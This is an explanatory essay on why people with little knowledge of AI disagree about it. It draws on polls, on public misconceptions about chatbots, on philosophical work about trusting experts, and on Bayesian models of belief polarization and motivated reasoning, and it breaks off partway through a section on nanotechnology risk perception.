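# Why People Who Know Little About AI Disagree About It: Trust in Experts, Hype and Motivated Reasoning

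## What people disagree about and how little most of them know

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising faces or writing essays. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the best-known examples have been chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in fluent prose. In a February survey for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 49% of American adults said they use one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Few of these users could explain how the program arrives at an answer, and fewer still could check what engineers or critics claim about it. They still have opinions about AI, and they disagree with one another. In June 2026, 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly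 wary of AI*).

### Four disputes

Pollsters often ask what people think of "AI" in general, which combines at least four disputes. People disagree about what AI can do now, what it will soon be able to do, whether it will help or harm them and their society, and whether it could escape human control or even kill all or nearly all humans. A person's view on one doesn't determine their view on the others. Someone can think today's chatbots are stupid and still expect them to replace workers, because employers may buy them anyway.

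Americans are almost evenly split on AI's present ability. In July 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person; 33% answered better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. More respondents favoured AI than humans on questions of fact (44% to 18%), fewer did on creativity (25% to 37%), and the two were close on complex reasoning (33% to 28%). Of the four disputes, this is the one a test could come closest to settling today, though probably not while the question uses a word as vague as "think". Some respondents also seem to have used the poll to express partisan feeling. Democrats were much more likely to rank AI above Republicans than above Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse.

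In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. No test of a present-day system could show that AI will never do so.

Pollsters have asked most often whether AI will help or harm, and people answer differently for society than for themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expect a positive one, and 31% expect both equally. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expect a negative one and 23% a positive one. People come closest to agreeing about jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next two decades, and only 5% expect more.

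*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, from the US magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. The danger may feel theoretical to people who have seen no sign of it in their own lives, as the magazine's analysts argued. Or perhaps "likely" is an easy box to tick, and many who tick it don't hold a belief that would guide what they do.

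Two well-known polls from 2025 each asked Americans one broad question about AI and got different results. Ipsos found them almost tied on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew found 50% more concerned than excited and only 10% more excited than concerned. To find out why, the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Among those who had thought only of effects on individuals, such as help with writing or finding information, 62% said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also thought of society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The interviews came after the answers, so people may have made up some of their reasons on the spot, and Second Raven was arguing for its own method. Even so, the gap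 is large enough to suggest that part of the disagreement over AI is between people answering different questions.

### What counts as knowing

A non-expert, or lay person, is someone who cannot personally check the technical claims at issue, however educated they are in other fields. A heart surgeon is a non-expert on language models, and a software developer is a non-expert on some of the most important claims about AI, such as whether a future system would resist its operators.

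Researchers measure knowledge in two ways that give very different results: objective knowledge is what a person gets right on a test, and self-rated knowledge is how much they say they know. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* summarises an online survey of 5,154 adults that Rutgers University researchers led in July 2026. Of these adults, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, they scored 48% on average. That is no better than guessing if everyone had to choose one or the other, but it shows slightly more knowledge if people could decline to answer and lost the mark for it. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%.

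Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor, concluded that AI use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." The survey results are consistent with this, but they could also mean that confident people take up new tools first.

Test scores can also mislead, because a question with a right answer can measure something besides knowledge. In surveys for the US National Science Foundation, about 45% of Americans agreed that humans evolved from other species, but 72% did when the question began with "according to the theory of evolution". Many people evidently knew what the theory says but did not agree with it.

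Educators use the wider term "AI literacy" for knowing enough about how AI systems work, and where they fail, to use and judge them sensibly. Some measures of it are poor. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and only 41% of daily users, knew what the abbreviation LLM (large language model) stands for. That question tests vocabulary, and a person could get it wrong and still have a good sense of when a chatbot's answer needs checking.

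### How people think chatbots work

The makers of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first train it to predict text. They feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it assigns sensible probabilities to each possible next fragment of a passage. They then adjust the same numbers further by training it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. After that the numbers stay fixed. To answer a question, the program computes the probabilities, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't look up a stored answer, although a company can build a product around the model that also searches the web and adds the results to the text the model works from.

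The claim that a large language model "just predicts the next word" is only partly right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists it as a misconception because it describes how developers train the model but leaves out what the finished product can do with its tools and extra training.

Most Americans don't know that chatbots write by predicting which words should come next. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the full dataset. Asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each one. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.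 Regular users did no better, at 27%. Somewhat more people, 39%, knew that the system gets its ability to write by learning from huge amounts of text, while 33% believed that programmers wrote down rules for writing.

The four answers about replies add up to 100%, so nobody can have answered "don't know". An earlier quiz, Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* from May 2023, did allow for uncertainty. Of its 5,101 adults, 32% knew roughly how language models produce answers and 53% were not sure. So many of Searchlight's 45% may have had no theory about databases and simply picked the answer that sounded most natural. They did not guess at random, since random guesses would have given each answer about 25%, and the database got nearly twice that while the hidden human got a quarter of it. People who have used search engines for years already have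 an idea of how a program that answers questions must work.

The public does know some things about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 74% agreed a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could inflate that number. But the survey also included false statements, and about two thirds of respondents rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Just over half said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. However, only 51% of Searchlight's sample could say what it means for AI to "hallucinate", the usual term for stating invented things as fact. Many people seem to have learned that chatbots make mistakes without learning the term for it or the reason.

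People fill the gaps in their knowledge of AI with borrowed language. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reports interviews in the United States and India in which people had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and fell back on "thinking" and "reading". Lin calls such makeshift explanations folk theories. Some play the technology down ("glorified autocomplete") and others exaggerate it into an emerging mind. Both researchers and lay people hold folk theories, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not how clever the person giving it is.

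People even think of different things when they hear the word "AI." When Pew asked for the first technology that came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). The rest gave a wide range of answers, including image generators, search engines and computers in general.

### Why ignorance is not enough

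The obvious explanation for disagreement among people who know this little about AI is their lack of knowledge. Scholars of science communication call this the deficit model: people disagree with experts because they lack information, so information will bring agreement. Some evidence supports it. Teaching can correct mistaken ideas about chatbots. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce nonsense, both before and after a lesson on training one. Misconceptions such as "searches the web" fell from 37 mentions to 10. Non-experts also admit doubt more often than experts do. KIRO 7, a Seattle broadcaster, reported that in Pew's comparison of the two groups, larger shares of the public answered "not sure" to many questions.

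The model has trouble explaining the answers of people who know little about AI. It predicts that people who know nothing about a subject will say "don't know" or, if pressed, guess, and that their guesses will vary widely. Yet in February 2026, when Pew asked whether AI would be good or bad for society over the next 20 years, only 13% were unsure. Three years earlier, 53% had been unsure how the most famous AI product of the day produced its answers. Awareness of AI grew in between, but the forecast is by far the harder question. Eileen Yam of Pew, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defended polling on such an unfamiliar subject by noting that 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI. That is enough for people to understand the question, but it hardly explains why so many gave firm answers.

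People's answers also follow patterns. In YouGov's July poll, heavy users of AI were more likely to rate it above humans at every kind of task than people who rarely or never use it, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect it to be good for society. The deficit model can explain a pattern that comes from a shared mistake, such as the database answer, but a mistake that everyone shares would shift everyone's views in the same direction. For ignorance to produce opposed camps, people must make different mistakes or listen to different sources, and that difference still needs explaining. People who know the subject also disagree. McClain and Park point to open dispute among experts over whether AI destroys or creates jobs, so lack of knowledge cannot be the whole cause.

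Four explanations are worth testing. The first is that people trust different experts. People who can't check a claim rely on someone who seems to know, and those who seem to know contradict each other, so two sensible people could disagree because they listened to different professors. The second is motivated reasoning, in which people gather and weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth, such as its fit with their party or values. If that is what divides people, more information may give each side more to argue with. The third is that people differ in knowledge and experience. A programmer who uses AI all day has seen different things from a teacher who marks essays written by it. If this explanation is right, people should agree more as they learn about AI and use it more, as the deficit model implies. The fourth is hype and backlash, in which people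 judge new claims by what became of old ones. People who remember grand promises that failed will discount the next one more than people who remember scoffing at something that worked.

No single kind of study can decide among these explanations. Experiments are the best tool for showing cause because they assign treatments at random, so a difference in people's answers afterwards must come from the treatment or from chance. But a treatment that lasts minutes, as in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), is weak evidence about opinions that people form over years. A single survey shows how many people hold a view and which views go together on one date. It cannot show whether using AI makes people like it or liking it makes them use it. A repeated poll can show change if the wording stays the same. Gottfried and colleagues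 report that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, but Pew dropped a short preamble from the 2026 question, so the final step is less certain than the others. Even a consistent series shows when opinion shifted but not why, and comparable long-run figures on AI are rare, as Our World in Data notes. Historical comparison, with nuclear power or genetically modified food, is the only one of these methods that follows a dispute over a technology from start to finish. However, there are few cases, and historians choose them already knowing how they ended.

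## How a non-expert decides which experts to believe

Of the four explanations, trust in different experts requires the fewest assumptions about human nature. People can disagree without being biased or stubborn if they trust different experts. They take someone else's word for nearly everything they believe, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they are usually right to do so.

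### Taking someone's word

Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that relativity theory is correct and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, but he had no evidence for any of it. Getting the evidence for relativity would have taken him years of training, and after his struggles with first-year calculus he doubted that he had the ability. He defended such beliefs by arguing that if a scientist has good reasons to believe something, and a lay person has good reasons to believe that the scientist has them, then the lay person has good reasons to believe it too. The lay person doesn't hold any of the evidence but knows that the scientist has done the necessary work.

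Hardwig called this epistemic dependence, and it applies to experts too. He described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured about 300,000 events to find the 47 they needed. None of them could have done the work alone, and many could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Thinking for oneself is therefore sometimes less rational than deferring to an expert. A patient can raise objections to a diagnosis, but only someone with a doctor's training can tell whether they are good ones, so the patient may have to accept that an objection is wrong even though it still seems convincing. A patient who asks a second doctor about the first then depends on two doctors instead of one.

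Hardwig allowed lay people to refuse to defer if they have reason to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is bowing to pressure from colleagues. Lay people also cannot settle a question by deferring when the best experts disagree, as they did about nuclear safety. A rational lay person should then suspend belief or, where that is impossible, admit to choosing on some basis other than reason.

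Experts disagree about what AI will do to society, yet most Americans gave Pew an answer when asked. By Hardwig's standard, many of them were overreaching unless they had a reasonable way to choose between experts who disagree. The novice/two-expert problem in philosophy is the question of whether such a way exists.

### Five kinds of evidence, tried on AI

Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), listed five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He thought these sometimes justify trusting one expert over another, but often don't. All five are hard to apply to disputes about AI.

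Novices struggle to judge experts' arguments because these rest largely on what Goldman called esoteric statements, which only experts can check. But novices can still watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent doesn't answer hers, she probably knows more. Goldman warned against relying on how quick and polished the answers are, since speakers can be coached in both.

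In arguments about AI, the exoteric statements, those a novice can check, support both sides. Anyone can recognise a chatbot's silly mistakes, and anyone who used one three years ago can see that chatbots have improved. Sceptics argue from the mistakes and enthusiasts from the improvement. They disagree about what present systems imply about future ones, which is an esoteric question that a novice cannot judge directly.

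Counting heads looks safer, and Goldman showed why it can mislead. A guru may have a thousand followers who repeat whatever he believes, and a rumour is no more likely to be true because four people pass it on. He made the point with probabilities. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The weight of their joint opinion is the product of two ratios:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

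P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

The top ratio is how much evidence X's opinion provides on its own. If Y would agree with X just as often whether X was right or wrong, the bottom ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have caught some of X's mistakes, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for holes in X's reasoning.

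David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. The guru example is open to doubt, because a follower who compared several gurus before choosing one gives the novice some evidence that the chosen guru is the best of them, even if the follower now copies every word. But the formula can account for this case. A follower who chose carefully is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, so the bottom ratio is above 1.

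AI researchers read the same papers and many have worked for the same few companies, so an outsider can't easily tell how many independent opinions a list of signatures contains. The outsider must also decide whose opinions to count. Even philosophers can mean different things by "expert". *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* discusses a definition on which an expert is someone able to help lay people with the relevant questions. By that definition, an engineer who builds chatbots may be an expert on why they make mistakes but not on how they will affect employment. The choice is harder for extinction risk. People who study the danger for a living mostly chose that work because they were worried, and people who build the systems may have chosen theirs because they weren't, so a count of opinions in either group partly measures who joined it.

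Credentials also depend on agreement among experts. Goldman pointed out that a university awards degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts that its own experts consider basic. Credentials therefore help a novice rule out a fraud, but not choose between two sides that both have the best credentials available. For example, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. Hinton warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

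An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cited a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of papers sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He concluded that if exactly one of two experts has a reason to mislead, the novice should prefer the other. With AI, the same interest can point either way. A company that sells AI has a reason to call it safe, but also a reason to call it dangerously powerful, because investors like powerful technology and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. People who warn about AI for a living need worried donors or readers, while professional sceptics need unworried ones. Goldman thought a bias across a whole field was more troublesome than one expert's bias, because the other experts a novice might consult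 would share it.

The last of the five kinds of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman considered perhaps the best. Track records are useful because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must have some knowledge that others lack. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are a huge number of possible wrong answers, as there were for the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon.

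AI researchers do have a record of this sort as builders, but their record as forecasters is shorter and harder to score. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because programs would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs now read some scans very well and hospitals still train radiologists, so admirers and critics can both cite the forecast. Success at building neural networks also doesn't show that someone can predict their effects on a profession. Human extinction is the forecast that matters most to many people, and it can't be scored in time because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true.

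A more radical doubt is whether expertise helps with forecasts at all. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Moti Mizrahi argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If he is right, Hardwig's rule fails for forecasts about AI, because a lay person would have no good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. The argument applies less to questions about how existing systems work, which researchers can test.

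Using any of the five well also takes some expertise. A novice needs to know something about the field to judge whether two scientists are independent, or whether a forecast came true. So two careful people could trust the same expert to different degrees without either making an obvious mistake.

### One warning, three listeners

A small piece of probability shows how much that difference matters. Someone warns of a danger, H. With probability r this source is reliable, meaning that it warns if the danger is real and otherwise does not. With probability 1 − r it is unreliable, and then it warns with probability q whatever the truth. So the chance of hearing a warning is

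P(warning | H) = r + (1 − r)q if the danger is real, and

P(warning | not H) = (1 − r)q if it isn't.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) sets out and tests a version of a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

Ann and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and they hear the same warning about it. Ann mostly trusts the source (r = 0.8) and thinks that if it is unreliable, it is as likely to warn as not (q = 0.5). Ben thinks it is probably an alarmist (r = 0.1, q = 0.9). In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 200. Under Ann's assumptions, the source would warn in 90% of those 200 and in 10% of the other 800, giving 180 true warnings and 80 false ones. After the warning, she should therefore put the chance of danger at 180 out of 260, or 69%.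 Under Ben's assumptions, the source would warn in 91% of the real cases and 81% of the others, so he should raise his estimate only to 22%.

A third listener, Cara, also starts at 20%, but she thinks the source is more likely to warn of a danger that isn't real than one that is. She might believe that a company with a weak product will call it dangerous to make it sound impressive, while a company with a dangerous product will keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. If she puts the chance of a warning at 50% when the danger is real and 70% when it isn't, the warning should lower her estimate.

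| Listener | Warnings in 200 cases of real danger | Warnings in 800 cases without danger | Belief in the danger before | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 180 | 80 | 20% | 69% |
| Ben | 182 | 648 | 20% | 22% |
| Cara | 100 | 560 | 20% | 15% |

All three correctly apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief on new evidence. They started with the same view of the danger but ended as much as 54 points apart because they disagreed about the speaker.

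Ann's numbers also show how much Goldman's point about copying matters. If a second source gives the same warning, and she considers it independent of the first and equally reliable, she should go from 69% to 95%. If she learns that the second source merely repeats the first, she should stay at 69%. A reader who thinks ten scientists became worried independently will therefore react very differently to their open letter than a reader who thinks nine of them are repeating the tenth.

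### Trust changes too

The warning should also lower Ann's trust in the source. In her 1,000 imagined cases, 160 of the 260 warnings came from a reliable source, so her trust drops from 80% to 62%. She had thought the danger unlikely, and a person who announces something unlikely is a little more likely to be unreliable. Ben's trust falls from 10% to about 2%. If the source then warned of a separate danger that both of them also rated at 20%, Ann's estimate of that danger would rise only to 51%, and Ben's would hardly change.

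Ben, who takes this source for an alarmist, would listen to it only if it said there was no danger. His trust in the source would then jump from 10% to 47%, and his belief in the danger would fall from 20% to 11%. In general, a statement counts for more in the model when it goes against what the source usually says.

The same arithmetic can make people trust those who already agree with them. Suppose Ann has a friend with the same r and q who starts out 80% sure of the danger. The warning raises the friend's belief to 97% and the friend's trust in the source from 80% to 86%, while Ann's trust falls from 80% to 62%. So when a survey finds that worried people trust experts who warn of danger and unworried people don't, the worry may have come before the trust.

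Real people behave roughly like this, at least in simple cases. Collins and colleagues asked 99 people, recruited mostly through a Swedish university's e-mail lists, how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then told participants who had made each claim and asked again. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief rose by an average of 1.84 points when the source was trustworthy, such as a clinical nurse specialist, and fell by 0.72 when the source was untrustworthy, such as a drug addict. A repeat with 79 people on an online work platform gave a rise of 2.23 and a fall of 1.73.

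The falls matter because Bovens and Hartmann's model can't produce them. An unreliable source in that model is only uninformative, so Ben can ignore a warning but can never take it as good news. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for sources that are wrong more often than chance, which Collins and colleagues call anti-reliable. Cara treats her source this way, and in computer simulations, groups whose members can do so typically split into opposed camps. Still, a drug addict on the merits of valium is an extreme case, and it doesn't show that people treat the average computer scientist as anti-reliable.

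The researchers also found that, among 131 people, a claim that fitted expectations raised the speaker's perceived reliability by 0.45 points and a surprising one lowered it by 1.12. When they repeated the study, the rise appeared again, but the fall shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Moving apart without bias

Belief polarization means that two people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, as Ann and Ben did. In the more puzzling form, they move in opposite directions, as Ann and Cara did. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that this can be a correct response to evidence, though psychologists had long treated it as proof of irrationality.

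Their simplest example is a chess game. Two spectators glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different ideas about who is playing white. Jern and colleagues worked out when people who agree about how the evidence arises, and differ only in their starting beliefs, can move in opposite directions like this. If the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis, they must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions when something else also affects the evidence or its meaning, as the choice of colours does in chess. In simulations of such situations with randomly chosen probabilities, this happened in about 5% to 12% of cases.

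Jern and colleagues applied this to a well-known 1979 experiment on polarization, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side became surer of its own view. Jern and colleagues assumed that each side thinks most experts disagree with it, and that studies mostly reach the right answer if the expert consensus is right but give random results if it is wrong. Two contradictory studies then suggest that the consensus is wrong, which each side takes as support for its own view. With their illustrative numbers, a supporter who was 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime should become 88% sure, and an opponent who was 20% sure should drop to 12%.

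Nobody knows whether the people in the 1979 experiment thought this way. The researchers who proposed this explanation said explicitly that it was possible and that the original data could not rule it out. One can explain almost any reaction as rational with enough freedom to choose what people assumed beforehand, so a test of the idea has to specify those assumptions in advance.

Jern and colleagues tried this with 417 people online, who had to diagnose a patient with one of four invented diseases, grouped into two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was. Participants named the more likely class, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again. In the first version, one test pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one from the opposite class, so participants should have dismissed the rare result as a false alarm and become surer. In the second version they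 should have become less sure, and in a control version their confidence should not have changed. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer in the first version, compared with 22% in the control, and 63% became less sure in the second, compared with 39% in the control.

People therefore tended to respond to what the evidence meant given their starting beliefs, but many did not. Among people who weren't asked the extra question about accuracy, the most common reaction in the version that called for more certainty was to become *less* certain (40%). The experiment shows that some polarization can be reasonable. It gives little evidence of how much polarization outside the laboratory is reasonable, and it used diseases that nobody had any feelings about.

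Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, studied how people revised their belief in climate change, a subject people have feelings about, after learning how far scientists agree on it. They fitted a network of probabilities like Jern's to the results. A small number of American conservatives believed in climate change less after learning of the agreement, and in the fitted network, active distrust of climate scientists explained this. These people resemble Cara. Someone who thinks scientists agree because they are colluding will see more agreement as a reason to distrust the scientists and will learn nothing from it about the climate.

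### What a consensus teaches people about scientists

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) examined this reasoning in most detail in *Learning from and about scientists*. They asked a representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated from 0 to 100 their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides. Skill meant the ability to find out the truth, and bias meant a tendency to take a position whatever the evidence.

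The 847 people in the control group saw nothing else. On average, their belief rose by 0.24 points for every extra point of consensus, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. Democrats began higher than Republicans, but both rose. As consensus rose, participants rated the scientists who accepted climate change as both more skilled (0.15 points for every point of consensus) and more biased (0.11). These ratings are compatible, because one would expect near-unanimity both from able people who have found the answer and from people who have united to defend a shared position.

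The researchers estimated that these opinions of the scientists accounted for about two fifths of the effect of consensus on belief, and that perceived skill accounted for most of that share. The share was similar in a second sample of 521 people but only 9% in a third sample of 1,446, so its size is uncertain. The researchers also had to assume that opinions of scientists shape beliefs about climate and not the reverse, because they did not assign those opinions at random.

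Responses varied widely around the average. For about a quarter of participants, belief fell overall as consensus rose. Fifty-four percent of participants reported less belief at 99% consensus than at 97%, although some of that must be noise, since people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The best predictor of a drop was whether the person had also come to think less of the scientists' skill. Age, education, income, party and general trust in university scientists did not reliably predict a drop.

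The other participants first read a paragraph about either the long history and foundations of climate science or how scientific institutions limit bias. The researchers assigned the paragraphs at random, so this is better evidence of cause. Reading the history raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points out of 100 beyond the effect of consensus, and raised the perceived skill of the scientists who accept it by 2.1 points. The paragraph about institutions had a weaker and less certain effect on belief. Neither paragraph changed perceived bias much, though the one about institutions was written to reduce it.

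The consensus levels were all hypothetical, and each person answered for all five in turn, which may have prompted answers that rose neatly with the numbers. The sample was also entirely American. But the experiment does show that people use reports of what experts think to judge the experts as well. Publishing a figure for how many AI researchers expect a catastrophe is therefore likely to change some readers' opinions of AI researchers.

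### Where the first trust comes from

The model takes Ann's 80% and Ben's 10% as given. Collins and colleagues say that the Bayesian approach does not explain how to judge a source's initial reliability. It describes how people with different starting points should update their beliefs, and most of the difference between Ann and Ben existed before the warning.

It also doesn't show whether their trust is deserved. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI systems and distinguishes actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. The same distinction applies to the people who talk about those systems. Ben's 10% is a mistake if the source has a long record of good forecasts, and Ann's 80% is a mistake if the source has predicted disaster every year for twenty years. Each of them would do the same sums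 in both cases. Polls can measure how much people trust AI scientists and company leaders, but not whether that trust is earned.

Trust may also explain less than the example suggests. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (2022) reports that people's trust in science and the media affected their factual beliefs but mostly did not narrow the gap between people with opposed political attitudes. Climate was a possible exception, though the effect there was small. If political opponents disagreed only because one side distrusted scientists, opponents who both trusted scientists should have disagreed much less. One reason they didn't may be that people's values affect which scientists they see as experts, so two people who trust science can have different scientists in mind.

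## Experiments on motivated reasoning, from nanotechnology to climate change

If people's values affect which scientists they see as experts, trust alone can't explain why they disagree. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people lean toward the experts, facts and arguments that support what they want to be true. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested this theory for decades, most often on Americans, and on subjects such as nanotechnology, gun laws and climate change. Their results are hard to interpret because people who want a conclusion to be true usually believe it already, so experimenters can't easily tell whether the desire or the existing belief led people to favour it.

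### What wanting does to reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two goals people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for both, but most later writers use the term only for directional goals.

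Kunda argued that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they accept the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Their bias affects which memories and arguments they find as they build that case. A student who wants to do well at university may recall her good marks more easily than her bad ones and think of reasons why her temperament suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

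In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, researchers led some students to think that extraverts are more successful and others to think that introverts are. The students then rated themselves higher on whichever trait they now associated with success. But extraverts who wanted to be introverted still described themselves as extraverts, only less strongly, because what they already knew about themselves limited how far their self-ratings could shift.

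Accuracy goals also affect reasoning. People who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions, but not if they learn they will have to do so only after seeing the evidence. So the goal seems to change how people take in evidence, not only what they are willing to say about it. Wanting to be right can also lead to worse judgments if a person's favourite method of reasoning is a bad one.

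In the 1970s, critics argued that all the evidence for directional goals could be explained without a motive. A student who has always done well has good grounds to blame one bad mark on a bad exam, and she would draw that conclusion even if she didn't care about her marks. Because researchers could explain each result with or without a motive, some theorists doubted that experiments of the kind then in use could ever settle the question. The same dispute returned decades later in research on politics.

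### From ways of life to two scales

Kunda's theory doesn't specify which conclusions people want. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had proposed an answer for questions of danger in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for those who do it. They argued that people therefore notice the dangers that discredit ways of life they oppose, and overlook those that would discredit their own. Their main example was pollution and other environmental harm. People who admire business have a reason to doubt that factories do much damage, while people who think business makes society unequal have a reason to believe they do.

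In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes how he and his collaborators turned Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk into something they could measure. In their version, which they call cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of the groups they belong to. Douglas and Wildavsky had explained such beliefs by their usefulness to the group, but Kahan looked for the cause in the psychology of individuals, who pursue their own ends and use ordinary mental shortcuts.

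Kahan's method places each person on two scales. The first runs from individualism to communitarianism, and measures whether they think people should look after themselves or society should look after its members. Individualists agree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." The second runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and measures whether they accept differences of rank, such as those between men and women or rich and poor. People at the hierarchical end agree with the statement "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."

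The two scores together put a person in one of four groups. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects everyone on it to know their place. Egalitarian communitarians have the opposite values. The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will dismiss warnings about industry and technology and that egalitarian communitarians will take them seriously.

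Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each outlook, so one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory made no prediction about such a person. Kahan's scales avoid this problem, but Douglas herself thought they had an American feel, and Kahan suspected they would work badly if simply translated into another language. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that outlooks belong to institutions, so the same person may think one way at work and another at home. Kahan replied that researchers could test this by moving people at random between settings, which nobody had done.

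Another problem is that many of the statements are about government and regulation. If individualists also worry less about the risks of industry, a survey may have measured the same political attitude twice. An experiment avoids part of this problem because it can show whether people with different values react differently to the same information.

### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. When Kahan, Braman and colleagues studied opinion about it in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), most Americans knew almost nothing about it, so few had a position to defend. Polls had found that the people who knew the most about nanotechnology liked it the most, and some researchers concluded that support would grow as knowledge spread. Kahan and colleagues predicted that information would instead divide people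 according to their values.

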